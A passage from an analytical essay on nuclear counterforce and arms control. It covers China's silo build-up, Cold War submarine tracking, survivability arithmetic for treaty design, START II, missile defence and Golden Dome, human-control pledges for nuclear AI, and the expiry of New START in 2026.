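Counterforce can also make a rival spend money on tunnels, decoys and patrols instead of offensive forces. Green and Long argue that some of China's countermeasures would hurt it more than they helped. For example, a heavy launcher climbs a steep mountain road slowly and could lose its brakes on the way down. During the Cold War, the Maritime Strategy aimed for a similar effect by keeping Soviet attack submarines at home.

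But the attacker also has to build more weapons. Bowen says American planners would want two warheads for each Chinese silo, because a single weapon may fail. If each had a 90 per cent chance of success, one warhead per silo would leave 35 of 350 silos intact, while two would leave three or four. Every silo China digs therefore requires two more American warheads, whether or not it contains a missile. The United States is also badly placed to expand production. Its new land-based missile is four years late, its next missile submarine is about 18 months late, and one of the two plants meant to make plutonium cores for warheads is unlikely to start work before 2035.

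Russia might lose a long competition because war has strained its economy, but Glaser and Fetter warned that China could compete more effectively than the Soviet Union did.

### Agreements that only one side keeps

Trachtenberg calls arms control with today's Russia and China a "chimera". He argues that both governments want to overturn the American-led order, so they do not share Washington's interest in stability and are unlikely to sign anything that benefits it.

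The objection is especially strong against promises that nobody can verify, such as a pledge not to trail missile submarines. If China secretly broke the pledge while the United States kept it, American crews would lose the skills they would need to resume trailing. Even a treaty with inspections can stop working while one party still wants it, as New START did when Russia suspended it in 2023.

The usual response to worries about cheating is to ask what the cheater would gain. Bowen applies this to the fear that Russia might secretly load more warheads onto its existing missiles. Those warheads would not add launchers for American forces to destroy, so by the logic of damage limitation the United States would not need more weapons in response. Extra launchers would add targets, but American intelligence would very probably detect them. If China broke a pledge not to trail submarines, it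 would still have to find American submarines, which even opponents of submarine sanctuaries consider very safe.

This answer is good enough for pledges that protect a weaker force from a stronger one. But it would be a poor reason to trust an unverifiable pledge if China or Russia developed a sensor that worked well against American submarines. The United States could reduce that risk by continuing its own research and reserving the right to withdraw from the pledge.

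Green and Long raise a different problem, that American restraint may not reassure China. The satellites and drones that could find Chinese missiles also have conventional uses, so the United States will buy them anyway, and Beijing will assume they threaten its missiles. If Green and Long are right, American declarations of restraint will achieve little. Limits that China can observe, such as a cap on radar satellites, would be more convincing but would also weaken American conventional forces somewhat.

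### What tracking Soviet forces achieved

Cold War history is the best evidence that hidden forces can be found. Long and Green (2015) argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that American intelligence had important and under-appreciated success in tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles, and that retaliatory forces were far more vulnerable than most analysts believed. They cite evidence that the United States intercepted the communications of mobile missile launcher crews.

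The record at sea is more detailed. On 17 March 1978 the attack submarine USS Batfish, towing a 1,100-foot sonar array, intercepted a Soviet Yankee-class missile submarine in the Norwegian Sea. The Batfish had sailed from Virginia specifically to meet it. According to an account from the Submarine Force Museum, Norwegian intelligence and American satellites had warned that the Soviet submarine was about to leave port, and seabed sonar then detected it as it rounded northern Norway.

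According to *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war*, an American submarine followed nearly every Yankee-class submarine that came within missile range of the United States, ready to sink it. By the same account, this success depended on Soviet submarines staying noisy, their commanders not knowing how often they were followed, and their patrols continuing in the open sea. The last condition began to fail when newer Soviet submarines withdrew to bastions, and later designs were also much quieter.

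These operations show that the United States could have destroyed part of the Soviet force, but not that it could have limited the damage from a nuclear war to a tolerable level. Other submarines were in port or in defended waters, and the Soviet arsenal eventually exceeded 10,000 warheads, most of them on land. Glaser and Fetter conclude that the United States spent heavily on the ability to destroy Soviet forces long after it had lost any realistic chance of meaningful success.

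Little direct evidence shows how the tracking affected Soviet policy. An advantage that depends on secrecy could save lives in a war, but it cannot intimidate an enemy who does not know about it. Once Moscow suspected the danger, it had reason to hide its forces better. It kept submarines in bastions and put more missiles on trucks and trains, though longer-range missiles would have made bastions attractive anyway. Supporters can argue that this diverted Soviet money into defence. They would find it harder to argue that the tracking made Moscow more moderate, since Soviet policy changed most after Gorbachev took power, for reasons that had much to do with domestic politics.

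### Why China is building more missiles

American restraint might slow China's nuclear build-up if China is building mainly because it fears American counterforce, but it might only help China catch up if China wants more power over its neighbours. The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) takes the second view. It treats the build-up as a way to coerce and deter Washington, and predicts that China will reach parity by the mid-2030s.

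The size of the build-up does not settle the question. Suppose Chinese planners want 30 warheads to get through and expect American forces to stop a share s of those they have. They need

N = 30 / (1 − s)

| Share they expect the United States to stop | Warheads needed |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 300 |
| 95 per cent | 600 |
| 97 per cent | 1,000 |

A purely defensive Chinese planner who expected American sensors and interceptors to improve could therefore want about 1,000 warheads, which is how many US intelligence expects China to have by 2030. A planner seeking parity for political reasons would also reach that number while building a larger force.

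China's choice of silos gives a little more evidence about its aims. Silos are an odd choice if it only wants to hide its missiles. They make more sense if it plans to launch on warning or wants to make the United States use up warheads on them, either of which would be a response to counterforce. But silos also let a country deploy many missiles quickly, which would suit a more ambitious government equally well.

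Kroenig had hoped for a compromise in which China would keep a small but secure retaliatory force and the United States would keep a larger force able to limit damage. He reported that Chinese participants in unofficial meetings welcomed the idea. In 2016, when China had about 45 missiles that could reach American cities, Glaser and Fetter cited a forecast of slightly more than 100 by 2030. China has instead built about 350 new silos. Either its leaders always wanted more than Kroenig thought, or they concluded that a small force would not stay secure against a superior American one.

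Cooper and Bowen also interpret recent history differently because they define restraint differently. Cooper counts weapons, and by that measure the United States showed restraint and got nothing in return. Bowen points out that Washington left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and kept pursuing damage limitation. He thinks Russia probably developed weapons such as the Avangard glider and the Poseidon nuclear torpedo to get past American defences. He argues that nobody has yet tested whether China or Russia would respond to restraint in counterforce and missile defence. That is a fair point, but it also means there is no evidence that they would.

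### A strategy for two nuclear rivals

China's nuclear buildup means that the United States may soon face two rivals with large arsenals. In guidance issued in November 2024, the Biden administration told the military to plan to deter several nuclear-armed adversaries at once and acknowledged that this might require a larger force, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2025). The Federation of American Scientists notes that the guidance did not order an increase or specify whether American forces must be able to limit damage against several adversaries at the same time. In 2013, by contrast, the government had concluded that it could safely cut deployed weapons to as much as a third below the New START limit.

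Bowen counts roughly 1,600 deployed US warheads. Assigning two to each of China's 350 new silos would take 700, leaving about 900 for every other target in China and Russia. Supporters of expansion could solve this by moving stored warheads onto existing missiles, which would bring the deployed total well above 2,000.

Keith Payne, Vipin Narang and three co-authors make a more moderate case in an article posted by the MIT Center for International Studies. They want a force "somewhat larger and certainly more diverse", and say it need not match the combined Russian and Chinese total. Lyons (2026), in *Beyond Strategic Sufficiency*, adds that the force should be able to deter both rivals at once while reassuring allies in several regions and allowing for delays in new weapons.

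Bowen objects that extra warheads would cover more silos but would not find mobile missiles, so some retaliation would still get through. Russia and China would probably build more in response. He wants the United States to stop trying to target everything, offer both countries a treaty, and spend money on factories so that it could expand its arsenal later. He concedes that if China keeps building rapidly after 2030 and Russia expands too, Washington may have to deploy more. An essay in War on the Rocks goes further and proposes that the United States stop targeting nuclear forces, their command systems and enemy leaders altogether, arguing that enough Russian and Chinese weapons will always survive.

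The Pentagon may now be moving part of the way towards Bowen's position. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) describes a nuclear strategy review led by Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy. NBC News reported in August 2026 that the review would put less emphasis on damage limitation. Colby said that month that because both the United States and China have nuclear weapons, "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". He came close to acknowledging that the two countries are vulnerable to each other, which American officials have traditionally refused to do. He also said that he was announcing no change of policy and that the review would stay secret, Breaking Defense (2026) reported.

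Colby wants more options for limited nuclear war in place of plans that a president might refuse to carry out. The Arms Control Association welcomed the possible end of damage limitation but opposed building more tactical weapons because nobody can be sure that a small nuclear war would stay small. Tactical weapons have shorter ranges and usually smaller yields. Wilkins (2026) reported in *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons* that two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley, urged the defense secretary on 24 November to drop the plans. Some Republicans in Congress object to the possible end of damage limitation. Congress has already paid to reopen missile tubes on submarines and told the Pentagon to plan for more warheads on land-based missiles.

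If the United States abandoned damage limitation, it would give up much less by agreeing to leave Chinese missile submarines and mobile launchers alone. But a strategy focused on regional nuclear war would still need sensors that can find mobile missiles, including shorter-range ones that China might use against American bases. Chinese planners who saw those sensors multiply would have little reason to believe the longer-range launchers were safe.

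## Designing a treaty around survivability instead of warhead counts

A treaty could reduce what an attacker gains from better sensors by rewarding each country for keeping weapons that are hard to destroy. New START hardly did this, because it counted each missile warhead as one whether the missile was in a silo or hidden at sea, and whether the missile carried one warhead or ten.

### Equal totals, unequal vulnerability

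Suppose a country keeps 1,000 warheads on 100 missiles in silos, ten to a missile. Its rival, which also has 1,000 warheads, fires two at each silo. Each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, so a silo has a 4 per cent chance of surviving both. On average four missiles survive, with 40 warheads between them. The attacker has used 200 warheads and still has 800.

Now suppose the country spreads its 1,000 warheads over 1,000 single-warhead missiles, each in its own silo. If the attacker again sends two warheads to each target, its 200 warheads reach only 100 silos and destroy 96 of them, leaving 904 warheads. Firing one warhead at each of 200 silos would destroy more, but would still leave 840 warheads. A treaty that counted only warheads would treat the two forces as identical.

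The difference comes from how many warheads the attacker destroys for each one it fires. If every missile carries m warheads, and the attacker fires n at each silo with a chance p that any one of them succeeds, the ratio is

E = m × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] / n

An attacker destroys 4.8 warheads for each one it uses against the ten-warhead missiles. Against the single-warhead missiles it destroys at most 0.8, so it uses up its own warheads faster than it destroys its enemy's. Better targeting can raise the chance that each warhead destroys its target, but even a perfect attack on single-warhead missiles uses one warhead for each one it destroys.

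The same ratio applies to missiles on trucks. In the earlier calculation, an attacker that could track a mobile launcher until the moment of firing needed 16 warheads to destroy it. If the launcher's missile carried four warheads, the attacker would use four warheads for every one it destroyed. If the attacker could also correct its warheads' aim in flight, it might need only one to destroy all four. Better tracking could therefore make multiple-warhead missiles on trucks, which are poor targets today, tempting to attack.

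A thousand missiles and silos cost far more than a hundred, so governments have a financial reason to put many warheads on each missile. A limit on warheads doesn't remove that incentive, and a limit on missiles alone strengthens it.

### Ten submarines and one breakthrough

The average number of surviving weapons can also be misleading. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and its rival has a 50 per cent chance of finding each one. If the searches succeed or fail independently, the chance of finding all ten is one in 1,024, so at least one submarine escapes 99.9 per cent of the time. Now suppose the rival is instead developing one new detection method that is equally likely to expose every submarine or none. Five submarines still escape on average, but the chance that any escape falls to 50 per cent.

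Ten more submarines would make the first fleet almost impossible to eliminate and would not help the second at all. Most real fleets face some mixture of the two dangers. If q is the chance that the rival has a method that exposes the whole fleet, and each submarine otherwise faces the same independent 50 per cent risk, the chance that at least one escapes is

P = (1 − q) × (1 − 0.5¹⁰)

Even if q is only 5 per cent, P falls to about 95 per cent. The chance of losing everything rises from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent, and nearly all of that risk comes from a possible breakthrough.

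Limits on sensing should concentrate on systems that could expose a whole force at once, such as a seabed network covering an entire patrol area or a large fleet of radar satellites. A cap on attack submarines addresses the smaller danger that they will find missile submarines one by one. A treaty cannot forbid a discovery in physics, but it might limit how widely a country deploys equipment that uses the discovery, as far as the other side can verify the limit.

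Treaties should also let countries keep more than one kind of hidden force. A radar satellite that finds mobile missiles will not necessarily find submarines. If each force faced an independent 50 per cent chance of complete exposure, the chance of both being exposed would be only 25 per cent. Cooper's proposed limits on mobile missiles would remove much of this protection, which Britain already lacks because it has only submarines.

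### The 1990 statement and START II

On 1 June 1990, while finishing START I, the American and Soviet governments agreed to make survivability an explicit goal of the next treaty. In a joint statement (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990), they promised to remove incentives for a first strike, put fewer warheads on each missile or bomber, and give priority to "highly survivable systems". They singled out heavy missiles and land-based missiles with several warheads for attention. They also wanted an "appropriate relationship" between offensive weapons and defences, and measures against a war caused by an "unexpected technological breakthrough".

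In *Preserving Strategic Stability Amid U.S.-Russian Confrontation* (2019), the retired Russian general Vladimir Dvorkin describes this as the first formal agreement on what strategic stability meant. He adds that under START I Moscow moved a larger share of its missiles onto trucks and trains, while Washington agreed to emphasise submarines. START I still allowed each side 6,000 warheads attributed to 1,600 missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005), and each could keep many of those warheads together in silos.

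START II, which George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed on 3 January 1993, went much further. It would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed warheads and allowed only one warhead on each land-based intercontinental missile. According to the Arms Control Association, Bush had called multiple-warhead missiles "the most destabilizing strategic weapons". Russia would have given up more, because it depended greatly on such missiles and was the only side with heavy missiles, which the treaty would have abolished.

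The ban did not apply to submarines, whose missiles could carry up to 1,750 warheads per country. This made sense while submarines were the hardest weapons to find. But it would have let each country put half or more of its warheads at sea, so a breakthrough in finding submarines would have undone much of the treaty's benefit.

START II never took effect, as the Arms Control Association's *START II and Its Extension Protocol at a Glance* recounts. The United States ratified the original text in January 1996. In 1997 the two governments agreed to extend the deadline for the cuts to the end of 2007, and signed separate agreements on which defences the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed. Russia ratified the treaty and the 1997 agreements in May 2000, on condition that the United States approve those agreements too. Congress never voted on the full package. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic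 Missile Treaty on 13 June 2002, and Russia announced the next day that START II no longer bound it. The Russian statement, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002), cited both the American failure to ratify the package and the withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

Moscow's condition made military sense. Single-warhead missiles are unattractive targets on the ground, but each one that survives carries only one warhead for missile defences to stop. Multiple-warhead missiles are a cheap way to overwhelm interceptors, so a country that gives them up needs some assurance about how many interceptors its surviving missiles will face.

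The treaty that replaced START II, signed in May 2002, set a lower ceiling of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads but dropped the ban on multiple-warhead land missiles. New START did not restore the ban. Arms control had made progress on warhead totals but had moved away from the goals of 1990.

### The problem of low numbers

Critics of deep cuts argue that a small arsenal is easier to destroy completely. Arithmetically, they are right if the attacker's abilities stay the same. In the example used to test Gottemoeller's forecast, an attacker that succeeded 99 per cent of the time at each of five steps destroyed about 95 per cent of the launchers it attacked. The table shows its chance of destroying all of them, assuming each launcher's fate is independent.

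| Launchers in the force | Chance of destroying every one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7 per cent |
| 50 | 8 per cent |
| 20 | 37 per cent |
| 10 | 60 per cent |

Dvorkin recounts that when Barack Obama suggested deep cuts might lead to a world without nuclear weapons, Vladimir Putin replied that countries leading in high-precision conventional weapons would then have "a clear military advantage". Cheating also matters more when arsenals are small. Fifty hidden warheads would add 3 per cent to an arsenal of 1,550, but 50 per cent to an arsenal of 100.

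The main reply is that a treaty would also cut the attacker's arsenal and could change what kind of weapons remain. In the earlier example, two rivals each had 1,000 warheads on ten-warhead missiles. If both cut to 200 single-warhead missiles in silos, an attacker that fired all of its missiles would destroy 160 of the victim's. The victim would be left with 40 warheads, the same number as in a strike without the cuts, but the attacker would have none left instead of 800. This fivefold reduction would make a first strike far less attractive.

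Dvorkin also doubts the threat from conventional weapons. He cites three Russian military experts who calculated that the United States could not carry out a simultaneous cruise-missile strike on even one Russian missile base west of the Urals. Conventional warheads do so little damage to hardened silos that an attacker would need an enormous number of them, and Russia would probably notice the preparations and put its forces on alert. This argument is persuasive for silos but less so for truck-mounted missiles, which a small conventional warhead can wreck if the attacker knows where they are.

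The reply also depends on everything useful to an attacker being reduced together. An ordinary nuclear treaty would not limit sensors, interceptors or conventional missiles, and each matters more as the number of nuclear targets falls. Deep cuts are therefore safest if governments scrap multiple-warhead silo missiles first and limit some of these other systems at the same time.

The danger is still distant for the United States and Russia. In 2019 Dvorkin thought they could realistically go no lower than about 1,000 strategic warheads each, which is plenty if they spread them over hundreds of launchers. He also thought this would leave them far ahead of every other country. That lead is no longer a safe assumption, since Rose Gottemoeller (2025) told the US Senate that China might have 1,500 warheads in 2035.

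### What each side would give up

*What comes after New START?*, an essay that Stanford University's CISAC posted in 2026, describes the basic difficulty with a three-way treaty. Washington and Moscow have usually negotiated on the principle of equality, but Americans might not accept a treaty that let Russia and China each have as many weapons as the United States. Weaver (2025), in *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, objected even to extending the bilateral limits when the United States was likely to face two nuclear peers.

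Equal warhead totals look less reassuring among three countries than between two, because two of the three could attack the other together. If each country had 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos, one attacker using all its warheads would leave its victim with 200 missiles. Two attackers acting together could aim two warheads at every silo and leave 40. Such a joint attack is unlikely, and submarines and mobile missiles would reduce its effect.

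The table compares five current designs.

| Design | Who would give up what | Effect on China's smaller force |
|---|---|---|
| Equal limit on launchers and bombers | All three accept a common ceiling. Washington counts some missile-defence launchers, and the other two leave sea-launched cruise missiles unlimited. | Equality in launchers, but not in warheads |
| Freeze on nuclear forces | China stops its build-up. The United States and Russia stop adding stored warheads to missiles. | Held at about a sixth of the American stockpile |
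| Limits on conventional missiles | Washington and Moscow restrict which bombers may carry long-range ballistic and gliding missiles. | China gives up nothing and may gain a little |
| Ban on space-based interceptors | The United States abandons a central part of Golden Dome. | Large benefit, since China has fewer warheads to get through |
| Package of separate deals | Washington limits defences, Russia limits its new types of weapon, and China stops making bomb material. | Growth limited without a fixed number of warheads |

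The launcher limit is the most detailed proposal. Acton and colleagues would count every launcher for ground-based missiles with ranges above 475 kilometres, every submarine missile tube, and every bomber able to fly more than 2,000 kilometres. Each would count as one, whether it carried nuclear or conventional weapons. In 2021 they estimated that China had about 1,000 such launchers and bombers, the United States 986, and Russia at least 800. The ceiling would be slightly higher than the largest of the three totals, so no country would have to start by scrapping weapons.

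The two concessions in this design concern launchers with more than one possible use. Washington would count its Aegis Ashore sites, land-based interceptor batteries in Europe whose launchers resemble those that fire cruise missiles from ships. China and Russia would accept that the cruise-missile launchers on American ships did not count. The figure of 475 kilometres is also a compromise. Moscow says a disputed cruise missile flies 480 kilometres, so the treaty could cover it without forcing Russia to admit it had broken the old 500-kilometre limit.

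If China wanted more launchers that could reach the United States, it would have to give up some that threaten Taiwan or American bases. The United States could likewise add a large number of regional missiles only by giving up some of the long-range ones aimed at China's nuclear forces.

But the design has a serious weakness when judged by survivability. It would count a silo missile with ten warheads the same as a truck-mounted missile with one, so each government would have a reason to load more warheads on every missile. Acton and his colleagues meant the limit to accompany New START or a successor, which would have capped American and Russian warheads. With no such cap in force, the treaty could push all three countries towards the vulnerable force in the first example. Negotiators could correct this by attributing a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, as START I did, and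 counting multiple-warhead silo missiles more heavily towards the ceiling.

The rough equality of 2021 may also no longer hold. The proposal counts a silo once it has doors, even if it is empty, and China has built about 350 new silos. If nothing else had changed, China's total under the proposal would now be around 1,350. Counting empty silos makes verification easy, but it discourages countries from using them as cheap protection, since an attacker that cannot tell which silos are empty has to aim at them all.

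A freeze would be much simpler. Daryl Kimball's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) proposes that the five recognised nuclear powers stop increasing their forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and pledge not to add warheads to their existing missiles. In an earlier version of the proposal, China, France and Britain would hold their arsenals steady only as long as the United States and Russia met their disarmament responsibilities.

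China would have the most to lose from a freeze on warhead numbers. With about 620 warheads, it could expect roughly 31 to get through if American forces stopped 95 per cent of them. If better sensors and interceptors raised that share to 97 per cent, fewer than 19 would get through, and the freeze would forbid China to make up the difference. A freeze is fair to the smaller force only if the threats to that force also stop growing. At a minimum, the freeze should let each country replace silo missiles with mobile or submarine-launched ones. *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (Messmer, 2026) expects China's silos to create pressure to fire early, and replacing silo missiles would ease that pressure.

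Limits on conventional missiles would deal with one of those threats. Acton and Vaddi suggest that a successor to New START should ban long-range air-launched ballistic and gliding missiles on bombers that the treaty does not count. The ban would cover Russia's Backfire bombers and American B-1Bs and B-52Hs converted to conventional use. Short-range tactical aircraft and the heavy bombers that the treaty counts could still carry such missiles. China would benefit slightly from the restriction on American bombers without having to sign the treaty.

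The measure would not cover ground-launched missiles. The American Dark Eagle, a hypersonic missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres, could reach mainland China from Guam, according to the Quincy Institute's *Strategic Prudence and Extending New START*. The three-way launcher limit would count it, which is one advantage of that design. Washington might get something valuable in return for restricting such weapons, because Russia justifies its short-range nuclear weapons as an offset to NATO's conventional strength. But the Pentagon relies on conventional missiles for many purposes besides threatening nuclear forces, and according to the CISAC essay, it will probably find the question of restricting them difficult.

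### Missile defence and Golden Dome

Interceptors matter most when few retaliatory warheads survive. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors for use against long-range missiles. If each stopped one warhead, they could stop all 40 that survived in the first example, but only about 5 per cent of the 840 that survived in the second. Real interceptors miss, and defenders would probably fire several at each warhead, so these figures exaggerate what the present system can do.

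A country planning its arsenal has to allow for both kinds of loss. Suppose it wants 30 warheads to get through, expects a share f of its force to survive a first strike, and expects interceptors to stop I of the survivors. It needs

N = (30 + I) / f

If one warhead in ten survives and there is no missile defence, a country that wants to deliver 30 warheads in retaliation needs 300. If interceptors can stop 44, it needs 740, and if they can stop 100, it needs 1,300. Each additional warhead the interceptors can stop gives the country a reason to build ten more. If half its warheads survived, it would need to build only two more. Protecting retaliatory forces therefore makes missile defence less provocative, and limiting missile defence lets a country feel safe with a smaller force.

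The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty used this logic, capping each side at 200 interceptors and later at 100. In a 1999 joint statement, reprinted in the Government Publishing Office's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1999), the American and Russian governments called the treaty fundamental to further cuts in offensive weapons. Three years later the United States withdrew so that it could build defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran.

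Golden Dome, the missile defence that Donald Trump announced in 2025, is far more ambitious. Trump put its cost at $175 billion, while the Quincy Institute cites a Bloomberg estimate of $1.1 trillion. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) identifies space-based interceptors as the most contentious part. These satellites would ram missiles while their engines are still burning. An interceptor that succeeded this early would destroy every warhead on the missile, so it would weaken multiple-warhead missiles both in their silos and in flight. Lamb and Grego oppose the programme in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (2026).

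Acton and colleagues proposed a treaty that would ban testing or deploying any space-based weapon for use against ballistic or gliding missiles. It would last fifteen years, with an option to extend. Satellites that detect launches or track missiles in flight would remain legal. Verification looks easier than for most of the limits on sensing, because a working system would need a long series of tests, and a country would struggle to hide all of them from its rivals' satellites and other sensors.

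The United States would make almost all the concessions under this treaty. In 2021 Acton and his colleagues could argue that it would be giving up space-based interceptors that were too expensive ever to deploy on a useful scale. Giving them up is harder to sell now that they are part of Golden Dome, President Trump's signature defence programme. Some opponents of arms control regard any link between arms limits and missile defence as a trap. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, argued that Putin would have used an extension of the old limits to work against Golden Dome.

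A ceiling on interceptors might be an easier compromise than a ban. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) gives the programme a narrower purpose than stopping every missile that Russia or China could launch. Stopping a few North Korean missiles, or a small strike on American leaders, would take far fewer interceptors than stopping a full Russian attack. Washington could accept a limit sized for that purpose. China would still worry, because such a defence might also stop the few missiles China had left after an American first strike.

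### Trading one concession for another

China and Russia would have to make concessions in return for limits on missile defence. Acton and colleagues suggest pairing the ban on space-based interceptors with two separate deals of the same duration. Russia would accept significant limits on the new types of weapon it has built to get past American defences. China would accept the halt in producing bomb material described earlier, which would cap its arsenal without a treaty setting a lower number for China.

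China could accept the cutoff only if the American threat to its forces stopped growing, so the two concessions belong together. A country that cannot build more warheads has to rely on f staying high and I staying low in the formula above. The cutoff would have been worth more to Washington in 2021, when China's arsenal was much smaller.

Russia tied START II to agreements on missile defence, and when Washington rejected one part of the package, both sides lost the rest. Separate deals that run for the same period would be less fragile than a single text, since one could survive for a while if another failed. Still, a government that had given up something valuable would not keep complying for long after its partner stopped. Acton and his colleagues admit that the diplomacy would be hard to arrange and that negotiators would have to accept whatever trades were available.

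### Treaties, political commitments and parallel steps

Most agreements that have cut nuclear arsenals have been legally binding. *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* (Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva, 2025) favours binding treaties because they define violations, set up bodies to handle complaints and are relatively hard to leave. Binding treaties are also the hardest agreements to conclude. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, but a political commitment needs no vote.

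The United States left both the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty after deciding that they no longer served its security (Congressional Research Service, 2026). But it had to give six months' notice before leaving the first, whereas a government can drop a political promise overnight. Six months is useful warning if a rival can respond by moving warheads from storage onto missiles, but it is much too short for a country that has scrapped its multiple-warhead missiles and would need years to build replacements. A treaty that linked such missiles to limits on interceptors would therefore need a notice period of several years.

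The form of an agreement also affects what each side will concede. Acton and his colleagues think a political promise not to deploy space-based interceptors would be easier to get approved in Washington, but that China and Russia would offer less in return. For a freeze, a political commitment may be enough, because a country that stops building can start again if its rival cheats.

Governments can also act in parallel without signing anything. In 1991 the United States announced that it would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons overseas. The Soviet Union promised in return to remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, among other cuts. These steps quickly removed thousands of weapons, but they included no inspections, and nobody outside Russia could confirm how fully it had complied. They also came at the end of the Cold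 War, when both governments wanted fewer of these weapons anyway.

Unilateral steps are easy to reverse. By 2014 the United States had reduced each of its land-based missiles to a single warhead, as START II would have required, although no treaty obliged it to. Congress has since told the Pentagon to plan for adding warheads to these missiles.

Parallel steps do have one advantage in dealing with China. A three-way treaty has to state whether China is equal to the United States and Russia, and either answer would be hard for at least one of the three to accept. With parallel steps, each country can limit what worries the others most without settling that question. For example, Washington could suspend tests of space-based interceptors while Beijing stopped digging new silos. Each could monitor the other by satellite and resume its own programme if the other did.

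## Official talks and the prospects after New START

American and Russian officials came closest to negotiating about non-nuclear threats to retaliatory forces in the autumn of 2021. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin had agreed that June to start a dialogue on strategic stability, and on 30 September the delegations set up two working groups. One would discuss the principles and aims of future arms control, and the other "capabilities and actions with strategic effects", a phrase broad enough to cover missile defences, cyberattacks, weapons in space and conventional missiles that could destroy nuclear ones. Russia had long wanted to discuss everything that might threaten its deterrent, while the United States wanted to include Russia's short-range warheads and its new types of delivery system.

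The group had almost no time to work. The next round of talks, in January 2022, dealt mainly with Russian demands about Ukraine and NATO. Washington broke off the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

Talks with China were even shorter. In November 2023 American and Chinese officials held their first arms control meeting in nearly five years. The Americans asked for more openness about China's build-up and suggested practical steps such as notice of missile launches. Beijing declined to hold a second meeting, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. It had also cancelled the maritime safety talks over Taiwan in 2022, so a future dialogue could easily end the same way. Beijing may also have declined because it had little to lose. The agenda would have required China to reveal more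 about its forces without limiting the American sensors and interceptors that threaten them.

### Promises of human control

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. They issued no joint statement, but Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on 16 November that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a broader promise in 2022 to keep humans involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out such a decision.

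These promises concern who decides to use nuclear weapons, and they do not limit a country's ability to find and target its rival's forces. Suppose a program searches radar images, locates 90 of a rival's 100 mobile launchers and assigns warheads to them. A president who reads the plan and orders the attack has kept the Lima promise. The 2022 wording would also require people to check the program's work, but that might only make the attack more accurate.

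A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches may restrict the more vulnerable country more. A government that expects to lose its leaders and command posts in the first minutes of a war has a reason to let a machine order retaliation. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, called Perimeter, for this situation. A promise of human control would rule out a fully automatic version without reducing the threat that made it attractive. Although the promise does not make any missile harder to destroy, it is still worth having because an automatic system might respond to a false alarm.

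In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. The resolution is not binding, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

Unofficial talks have come closer to addressing counterforce. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a September warning from an American and Chinese group whose work helps inform official discussions. The group said that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. A promise that humans will make the final decision does not give them more time.

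### The five-power process

China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France have held occasional talks on nuclear policy since 2010, in what diplomats call the P5 process. The talks are between officials, sometimes as senior as deputy ministers, but never heads of state. In January 2022 the five leaders issued a joint statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and that none of their nuclear weapons were targeted at each other or any other state. That assurance, like the American and Russian promise of 1994, was impossible to verify and easy to reverse.

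France, which chairs the process this year, proposed a wider agenda on 27 April 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) lists the agenda's main items: reducing strategic risks, halting production of material for bombs, bringing the nuclear test ban into force, and starting discussions on strategic stability. The strategic stability discussions could include sensors and command systems, but none of the five governments has said whether they have discussed these subjects.

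### The end of New START

Donald Trump and Putin were due to discuss arms control at their August 2025 summit, but the meeting ended before they reached the subject, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026). In September 2025, Putin offered to observe New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump told reporters this sounded like a good idea, but his government gave no formal answer. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, he rejected an extension and called for a new and better treaty. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that a "new era" of arms control had to include China.

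Critics of the old limits had a serious argument, since Putin's offer included no inspections and did not address China's build-up. But the limits gave mobile missiles some protection by keeping each side just short of the about 1,600 warheads needed to attack 100 launchers in the earlier example. The United States and Russia can now both exceed that number by loading stored warheads onto existing missiles.

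On the day New START expired, news reports said that American and Russian negotiators, meeting in Abu Dhabi about Ukraine, had worked out an understanding to observe the limits for at least six more months while they discussed a successor. The presidents had not approved it, and neither government published a text. The Kremlin said only that both sides would act responsibly and saw a need to start talks soon. Even if the understanding took effect, its six months would have ended in early August, and the talks on a successor had not started by late June. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026) reported the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, as saying then that Washington was signalling interest in discussing some aspects of strategic stability, but that no dialogue was under way.

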